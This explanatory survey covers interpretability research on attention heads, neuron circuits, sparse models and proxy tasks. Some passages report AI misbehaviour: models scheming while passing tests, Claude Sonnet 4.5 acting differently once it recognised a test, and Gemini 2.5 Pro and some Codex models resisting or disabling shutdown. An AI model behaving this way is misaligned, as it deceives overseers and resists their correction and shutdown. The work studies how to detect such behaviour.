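On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model gave common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. This suggests that other heads normally compensate.

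The earlier heads in this circuit matched features for first names with features for the preceding titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". A textbook previous-token head only has to find the preceding position, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use the meaning of the words as well, although Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects the attention scores. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found the textbook match between features for "Mary" at the current position and features marking the token after an earlier "Mary". The match between aunts' names contributed separately.

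The method also partly explained how the model chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The heads responsible tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the prompt called for a choice between options. But error nodes hid how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

For a different prompt, whole heads were again useful units. The prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that these heads used changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. Features made it possible to describe the heads' role more generally than a single task would have.

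These are case studies, and Kamath and colleagues do not report how often the method works. The number of feature pairs is also a problem, because 100 active features at each position produce 10,000 pairs per head for every pair of positions. The softmax makes attention to one position depend on the scores at the others, and explaining one high score does not show why the others were lower. The researchers can inspect those other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

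### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Other methods look for structure in the attention weights or in the signals between heads. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes into one token and reads from another, and that cause a head to attend there. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into small, interpretable parts. These include parts for categories of meaning and for "binding", which is how a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together.

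Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the model's weights. It tries to write them as a sum of simple parts, of which only a few are needed on any one input. For an attention head, this could mean writing the query-key product as

$$W_Q^{T}W_K=\sum_r u_r w_r^{T},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_{ij}=\sum_r (u_r\cdot x_i)(w_r\cdot x_j).$$

One part of the weights might respond to a title at one position and a first name at another. Any matrix can be decomposed into parts in many ways, so the difficulty is finding a decomposition whose parts have separate roles. A part could also span several heads, which would help if the model divides one job among them. If the parts add up exactly to the original weights, there is no reconstruction error to explain. In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues surveyed these methods and described initial success in settings much smaller than a frontier model.

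### Using the model's own neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether researchers need a trained substitute. It argues that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons for two reasons.

First, many studies used the wrong baseline. They often measured the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. The layer's second matrix mixes these activations together, so a small group of active neurons can affect every coordinate.

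The other reason is that researchers estimated each neuron's importance with integrated gradients, which can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which changes how the program calculates gradients. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the function $x\,\sigma(x)$ in its MLP layers, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $x=2$, the function's value is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. Multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18, which overstates the input's contribution. RelP holds $\sigma(2)=0.88$ fixed, so its estimate is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each half of the credit. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain them either.

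The main test was subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues used four sentence types from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues, who had built "sparse feature circuits" from SAE features. For each type, Arora and colleagues selected units using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on another 40. They measured faithfulness by replacing all units of the same kind outside the circuit with their average values. They also removed the circuit to check that little of the behaviour remained.

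Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output coordinates. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and neurons did about as well as SAE features in circuits of the same size. Based on its dimensions, the model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The researchers also found that RelP was the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark.

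Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives when the program had no contrasting sentences to use in selecting neurons. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using a different set of SAEs, supported the same conclusions.

A short list of neurons can still have complicated connections. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and selected edges instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

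They also repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

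This is strong evidence that researchers can find useful circuits without training an SAE or transcoder, which saves compute and avoids their reconstruction errors. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". A neuron can matter to one behaviour and also take part in many others, as superposition predicts. Grammatical number is a common, simple distinction, so rarer concepts may be spread over more neurons.

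It is still unclear how neurons compare with Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that the transcoders beat neurons on all their measures, but they ignored neurons below an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair test would have kept all the neurons. Their own numerical comparison used SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, and the two Dallas studies used different models. Arora and colleagues' suggestion to compare new dictionary methods with a proper neuron baseline is reasonable, particularly since supervised methods often outperform SAEs in practical applications.

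### Using language models to label the graphs

Researchers can now generate attribution graphs much faster than they can interpret them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for generating these graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. But labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a person one or two hours.

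Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini to label and group the features in attribution graphs. The model first describes each feature from five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and reviews the groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

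They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had labelled. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to it. The score was 80.8% when GPT-5 mini had grouped the top 50 features and 66.6% for the human groups. This test may favour the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini also formed its groups from written descriptions. In a second test, the model had to pick out the texts that activated features in the group, and the scores were 81.7% and 81.8%. Both tests measure whether a group has a consistent meaning, not whether its features have the same effect in the circuit.

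Patel and colleagues then tried 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. The correct answer became less likely when they suppressed that group and more likely when they doubled its activation. In two of the three failures, relevant features were in the graph but the program had not grouped them.

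Automatic labels also let researchers search for mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting they were. They reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model under study predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been representing the river before naming it. They did not report an intervention to test this.

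The labels were too coarse for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one set of features for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Even they at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. A labeller needs to know how such features connect to tell them apart, but Patel and colleagues' program does not use the connections or each feature's layer and position.

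*ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers as the study of neuron circuits, does use the connections. It groups neurons according to what influences them and what they influence, and a language model then summarises each group. The researchers tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about state capitals and cases of harmful medical advice, and repeated the analyses on Qwen3 32B.

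## The case for still aiming at complete understanding

Even the best attribution graphs and neuron circuits only partly explain a model's behaviour. Some researchers still aim to explain how an entire network works, a goal they call ambitious interpretability. Google DeepMind's team has turned to proxy tasks, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious goal in a personal capacity. He and his colleagues have trained small models with circuits simple enough for a person to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, goes further and argues that the neurons of ordinary large models are already mostly readable.

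### Why partial tools may not be enough

Gao's main argument is that different explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour. A model that passes every safety test may have the goals its developers wanted, or it may be scheming, behaving well for now so that it can pursue other goals later. More behavioural tests might never distinguish these possibilities, but the computations behind them should differ. Gao compares partial tools to printing a few variables from a faulty program. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can mislead the programmer. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly and can expose several mistaken assumptions at once.

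He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't say which changes would break it. Suppose a lie detector works because one group of heads carries a particular signal. Researchers who know this, and not just the detector's past accuracy, can check whether a new model still has those heads instead of waiting for the detector to fail.

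Supporters of the ambitious approach also think a line of research is promising if it could succeed after ten years of work, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the labour, even if its results look very limited today.

### What would count as full understanding

Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding. It could mean that a person can answer any question about the model unaided. Critics reply that a large model has absorbed too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. A weaker definition gives the person as much time as they need for each question. But to be certain of even one answer, they must rule out any hidden mechanism in the model that would change that answer, which again requires knowing everything in the model.

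A still weaker goal could be answers supported by good evidence but not proof. Critics say that self-repair and heads that oppose the right answer make even this hard, and they ask how it would differ from the pragmatic approach. The difference is that an ambitious researcher counts any unexplained computation as unfinished work, whereas a pragmatic one minds only if it worsens the result on a proxy task.

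An explanation might also hold only for some texts. Researchers could divide all the texts a model might see into small groups and explain its behaviour on each, yet still have no single explanation of the whole model.

Gao responds by proposing to measure progress without settling the definition. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so he wants researchers to use weaker tests for now and tighten them as methods improve. The IOI circuit shows why easy tests are not enough. A less complete version of it scored better on faithfulness, and the full circuit did much worse under causal scrubbing.

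A test that every method fails can't show which method is better, so the intermediate tests are essential to this plan. But researchers have little incentive to use them, because a circuit that passes a stricter test on the same simple behaviour looks no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one. Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

### Training a model with few connections

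In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make models simpler before analysing them. In an ordinary "dense" model almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero:

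1. Start with a dense model and take an ordinary training step.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping a smaller share of the weights as training goes on, until the model reaches the target.

If a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.02 and the rule keeps half of them, only 0.9 and −0.4 remain. The program still computes gradients for the other two, so either can return if a later update makes it large enough. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels.

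This makes a much finer computational graph practical. A node in the IOI circuit was an entire head, while a node here can be a single neuron or a single channel of a head's query, key or value vector. It can also be a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is one non-zero weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (a read, a neuron and a write) and two edges.

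Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, a program gives each node $i$ a trainable number $\tau_i$ and replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$\tilde x_i = H(\tau_i)\,x_i+\big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i ,$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and $\bar x_i$ is the node's average over the training text. Training lowers the loss on the task and the number of nodes together. Because $H$ is flat except at zero, the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The target is a loss of 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, it corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

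The researchers found that each circuit still did the task when they held everything outside it at its average, and that the rest of the model did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. They averaged over all the training text, which is stricter than averaging over prompts for the same task. Averaging over those prompts can leave task information in place, as happened at first in the IOI study.

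At any given level of task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted general text equally well. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the program removes nodes but keeps every edge between the remaining nodes. A dense model has far more of these edges, and some may not matter.

### A circuit for closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The model treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, and it must now produce a double quotation mark and a closing bracket. It does so as follows:

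1. Neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals at the opening token. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The "quote type" signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quotation mark.
3. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

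The head uses only one query-key channel and one value channel for this, so its matrix formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic:

$$s_{ij}=q_i k_j,\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j .$$

For example, the quote type could be 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 at all other tokens. If the head gives the opening mark an attention weight of 0.9, it outputs 0.9 for a double mark and −0.9 for a single mark. The circuit explains both what the head copies and why it attends where it does, which Anthropic's first attribution graphs could not do.

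The circuit does not explain everything its components do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text, but others did not. Gao and colleagues are still optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without choosing a task first.

### Counting brackets and tracking variables

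Gao and colleagues analysed two more circuits by hand. Each of the three analyses took about a day, and the researchers chose the tasks because the circuits looked simple.

In one task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token and copies a signal that marks opening brackets. If $b_j$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, its output after $n$ tokens is

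$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}b_j .$$

A head in layer 4 then uses $d$ to decide whether to signal a double bracket. Its score for the relevant tokens rises with $d$ and competes with a "sink", a fixed option that takes the attention when no other score is high. If the sink scores 10, a token scoring 5 gets less than 1% of the attention and one scoring 15 gets more than 99%. The head therefore signals a double bracket only when $d$ is large enough.

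This explanation predicts two errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give $d=0.2$, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. A long nested list should therefore look flat, and the full model did start closing such lists with only one bracket. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and adding one made the model close the list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence than a high faithfulness score because the researchers derived them from the mechanism and they held on new kinds of input.

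The bracket circuit was much harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges to other components. The simplified account also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without prompts for the task. They also merged some apparently redundant nodes by hand and warn that merging can hide superposition.

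In the other task, the model must remember whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with that copy and retrieves the type. The induction circuit has the same two-step structure. Gao and colleagues hope that patterns like this will recur in larger and denser models.

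### The cost of sparsity

A model with fewer non-zero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. In a wider network, training can choose from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer non-zero weights on average. For example, a million non-zero weights average 100 per neuron in a network of 10,000 neurons, but 10 per neuron in a network of 100,000.

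Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, so they do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They propose a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Gao's more immediate goal is a readable version of GPT-1, which might reveal patterns that make the next model easier to explain.

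*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports encouraging results for a related design, which uses a "TopK" rule to keep only the largest values. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active on 20 new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time. This accuracy is 43% higher, in relative terms, than for a dense model with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the dense model. Guessing would give 50%. The test covers only neurons, so it does not show whether attention also became easier to interpret.

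The remaining risk, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no short description can capture. Even if short descriptions exist, circuits at this level of detail would be extremely large, and researchers might need AI systems to interpret them.

### Bridges to an existing model

A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one and putting a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

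The researchers trained the sparse model to give the same answers as the dense model. Because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, the researchers also trained on hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. For example, a run might use the dense model's first two layers and the sparse model's last two. The final output should match the dense model's wherever the run crosses.

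To test the bridges, they looked for a meaningful channel in the sparse model and changed its activation by $\Delta z$. The decoder, a matrix $D$, converted this into a change in the dense model:

$$\Delta x_{\text{dense}}=D\,\Delta z .$$

On a prompt with a double quotation mark, moving the quote-type channel towards its value for a single mark steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A second test used Python's rule that a line such as `while True` needs a colon but `return True` does not. Changing the corresponding channel made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

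Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The bridges were useful for finding directions that control the dense model's behaviour, but the dense model may compute those signals with a different and messier arrangement of heads and neurons. To show that the sparse circuit explains the dense one, researchers would need to match the intermediate steps as well. Covering everything a frontier model does would take too many resources, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on texts about one important behaviour, such as deception.

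### The claim that ordinary neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers may not need to untangle neural networks. He had helped establish the opposite view. In 2020, he and his colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

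Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both images contain. A bullet train's nose or a pool table's corner also activates it, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The shared shape means the grouping is not arbitrary, but later layers must still use other neurons to tell them apart.

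Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining the same kind of image model. He changed the architecture but not the model's size or data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest models represented broader concepts. A small model might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were the main cause of polysemantic neurons, the smallest models should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

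He attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads to related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final list of patterns looks random to anyone who has not seen the intermediate steps.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate positively or negatively, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

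Coverage of the essay often compared the 90% figure with a 2023 project, also led by Cammarata, that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. The newsletter thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. Random sampling could shift this figure by about four percentage points either way, and the choice of criterion could shift it much more.

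Cammarata also argues that explaining everything may be easier than explaining only the most important parts. In passages that thezvi reprints, he compares the work to a crossword, where each answer narrows the possibilities for the answers around it. Deception, for example, may consist of many smaller mechanisms that researchers would recognise only after mapping the neurons around them. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes his prediction that "ambitious interpretability will be solved by the time we need it most".

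Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the company's valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### The technical evidence and the replies

On 10 November, Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit, so its results do not directly check the 90% figure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into distinct roles. Most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were still polysemantic.

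Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main neuron layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the strongest activations, although a small average increase in loss could hide serious damage on rare or difficult tasks.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The simulation is the more demanding test, because random text is often easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to baseball, for example, most random passages will have little to do with it.

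*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, a type of trained dictionary, closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, but many of them represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. Interpreting neurons one at a time may therefore miss concepts that the model represents across several of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) treats Cammarata's hypothesis as a reason to study neurons and their circuits directly.

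IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could become part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

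A correct label for every neuron in a language model would not explain what each combination of neurons does. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, which form about 105 billion pairs. Cammarata's crossword argument offers some hope, since known neurons limit what their neighbours can be doing, but nobody has yet shown that it works for an entire language model. Even for subject–verb agreement, the short list of neurons that Arora and colleagues identified had a very large number of connections.

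Others were more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Even Gao, who shares Cammarata's goal, was reportedly lukewarm.

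### What readable neurons would mean for attention heads

Cammarata's audit and the technical paper concern neurons in MLP layers. Their results do not carry over directly to attention heads, because a head has no equivalent of a neuron. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so each neuron is a distinct unit of the computation. The channels inside a dense model's head are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $M$,

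$$W_O W_V=(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V),$$

so a programmer could mix all of a head's value channels with $M$, undo the mixing in the output matrix, and get a model that behaves identically. An audit of single value channels could give different results for these two equivalent models. Sparse training removes most of this freedom, since mixing the channels would usually turn zeros into non-zero weights. That helps to explain why Gao and colleagues could treat single channels as nodes.

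Making each neuron respond to a single feature would not remove superposition from the residual stream either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, and the difference matters for attention heads because they read from the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap and a head can still receive a mixture of many signals.

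Readable neurons could still make heads easier to study. If an earlier neuron writes the vector $w$ and a later neuron reads with the vector $r$, then $r^{T}W_O W_V w$ measures how strongly a head connects them when it attends from the later neuron's position to the earlier one's. A researcher could list the strongest pairs to describe what the head copies. To explain where it attends, they could score pairs of neurons with the query-key matrices, much as Kamath and colleagues did with trained features. But several heads may share one job, and Gao and colleagues say that this overlap usually prevented Kamath and colleagues' method from producing simple attention circuits. Labelling neurons instead of trained features would not separate those heads.

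## The case for working on proxy tasks instead

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share the goal of explaining whole networks. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer a model completely, which would mean working out from its weights everything it computes. He thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could still help if developers combined it with other safety methods. That December, the team announced that it had dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering and would measure its progress on proxy tasks.

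The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for humanity. It argues that complete reverse-engineering is still far off, that researchers easily fool themselves without regular feedback, and that partial understanding has already been useful.

### Why the team changed course

The team thinks complete reverse-engineering is a long way off because of superposition, self-repair, and the growing share of behaviour that depends on long reasoning and tool calls. Sparse autoencoders have not overcome these obstacles. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, which suggests that the error contains real parts of the computation. The team also sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

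This is a judgement about the pace of research, and the team says it can't rule out that more time and investment would prove it wrong. Cammarata's claim in October 2026 that neurons are already readable directly challenged this judgement but did not change Nanda's mind.

The evidence that researchers fool themselves comes from the team's own work. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and at first judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what that implied about how useful SAEs were. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024. The team then tried using SAEs, predicting that a classifier built on their features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. The prediction mostly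 failed, though SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for. Unlike the reconstruction scores, these results gave the team grounds to cut back its SAE research.

The team's main example of useful partial understanding is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In Anthropic's safety tests, the model never showed misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developers intended), but it had become much better at recognising tests and acted accordingly. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

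$$v=a(\text{test})-a(\text{real user}),\qquad x'=x-\alpha v .$$

Here $a$ is the activation on each prompt, $x$ is the activation during the safety test, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. When the model's awareness of being tested was partly suppressed, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Lindsey's team did not need a circuit for this, or much understanding at all. The case is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help, but weaker evidence for the value of partial understanding. Google DeepMind's team classes it as a use of internals for control, not as interpretability. A better example of understanding is the discovery of features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. Researchers came across them while using SAEs to study invented answers. By changing these features, they could make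 a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when the question was easy.

### From a distant goal to a task on today's models

The team works backwards from AGI to something that researchers can test now:

1. Work out how the research could help AGI go well. For example, developers need a reliable way to evaluate whether a future model is safe.
2. Choose a more manageable goal on that path, which the team calls a North Star. Here, it could be to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
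3. Find a task on a current model that gives a clear result and tracks the North Star. Here, it could be to take a model that already acts differently in tests and suppress its awareness of them.
4. Try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.
5. Keep checking that the task still tracks the North Star, and replace it if it doesn't.

The table gives three of the team's other examples.

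| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future models | Train a known goal into a model and have researchers who don't know it try to find it |
| Detect deception by future models | Detect a current model's lies in a natural setting, such as when someone asks whether it faked a test |
| Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from its training data | Train on data where every example contains the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

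The simple methods in step 4 include rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations. In one project, the team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team stopped without tracing its internals. The same explanation may not hold for other models, as researchers at Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

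A project can also begin with open exploration and look for a proxy task at the end. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason in writing. They compared a reasoning model with its base model by measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider a step. Given "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. They concluded that it might already be able to backtrack but not to identify when it should. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

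The team limits this kind of exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks, though it accepts that some research needs longer. It advises researchers who have found no proxy task by then to either extend the period once or move on. It also recommends starting where a discovery is likely to matter, such as in reasoning models or real cases of deception. In the team's view, GPT-2 small does not qualify, because its quirks may not appear in frontier models. The team would expect a study like the IOI work to have a convincing North Star and proxy task from the start.

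### Telling a good proxy from a bad one

The team's criterion for a proxy task is whether success would make researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. Bayes' rule gives one way to make this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{progress}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{no progress}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{progress})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{no progress})}\times\frac{P(\text{progress})}{P(\text{no progress})} .$$

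Suppose researchers think a new method has a 20% chance of being real progress (odds of 1 to 4). If 80% of useful methods and 20% of useless ones would succeed at a task, success multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 50%. If 90% of useful methods and 80% of useless ones would succeed, the chance rises only to 22%, so the task was hardly worth doing.

Finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model passes this test. A model could have countless goals, so researchers would rarely guess the right one without a way to discover it. In the best-known version of the task, however, the researchers could search the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could find the answer. Success in that version is therefore weaker evidence of progress, although the team still values the work.

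Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor proxy task, because researchers can lower the error with a better design whether or not the features would help catch a scheming model. The team sees no clear North Star (ultimate goal) for this task. It would accept an SAE project that tried to find evidence of scheming, because the features would then have to be useful.

Even a good proxy task can become less reliable once researchers optimise for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a task by luck. If researchers try 50 independent variations and report the best, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. By Bayes' rule, a pass is then almost no evidence of progress, because it would probably have happened anyway. Testing the winner on fresh data would expose most of these lucky passes.

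Fresh data does not help when the task itself differs from the goal. Suppose a lie-detection benchmark contains 80 lies that the model admits in its written reasoning and 20 strategic lies that it doesn't. One detector catches all 80 admitted lies and none of the strategic ones, so it scores 80%. Another catches 70% of each kind and scores 70%. Researchers who choose by score will pick the first, even though it would be useless against a future model that never admits to lying. Testing on more examples from the same benchmark would lead them to the same choice.

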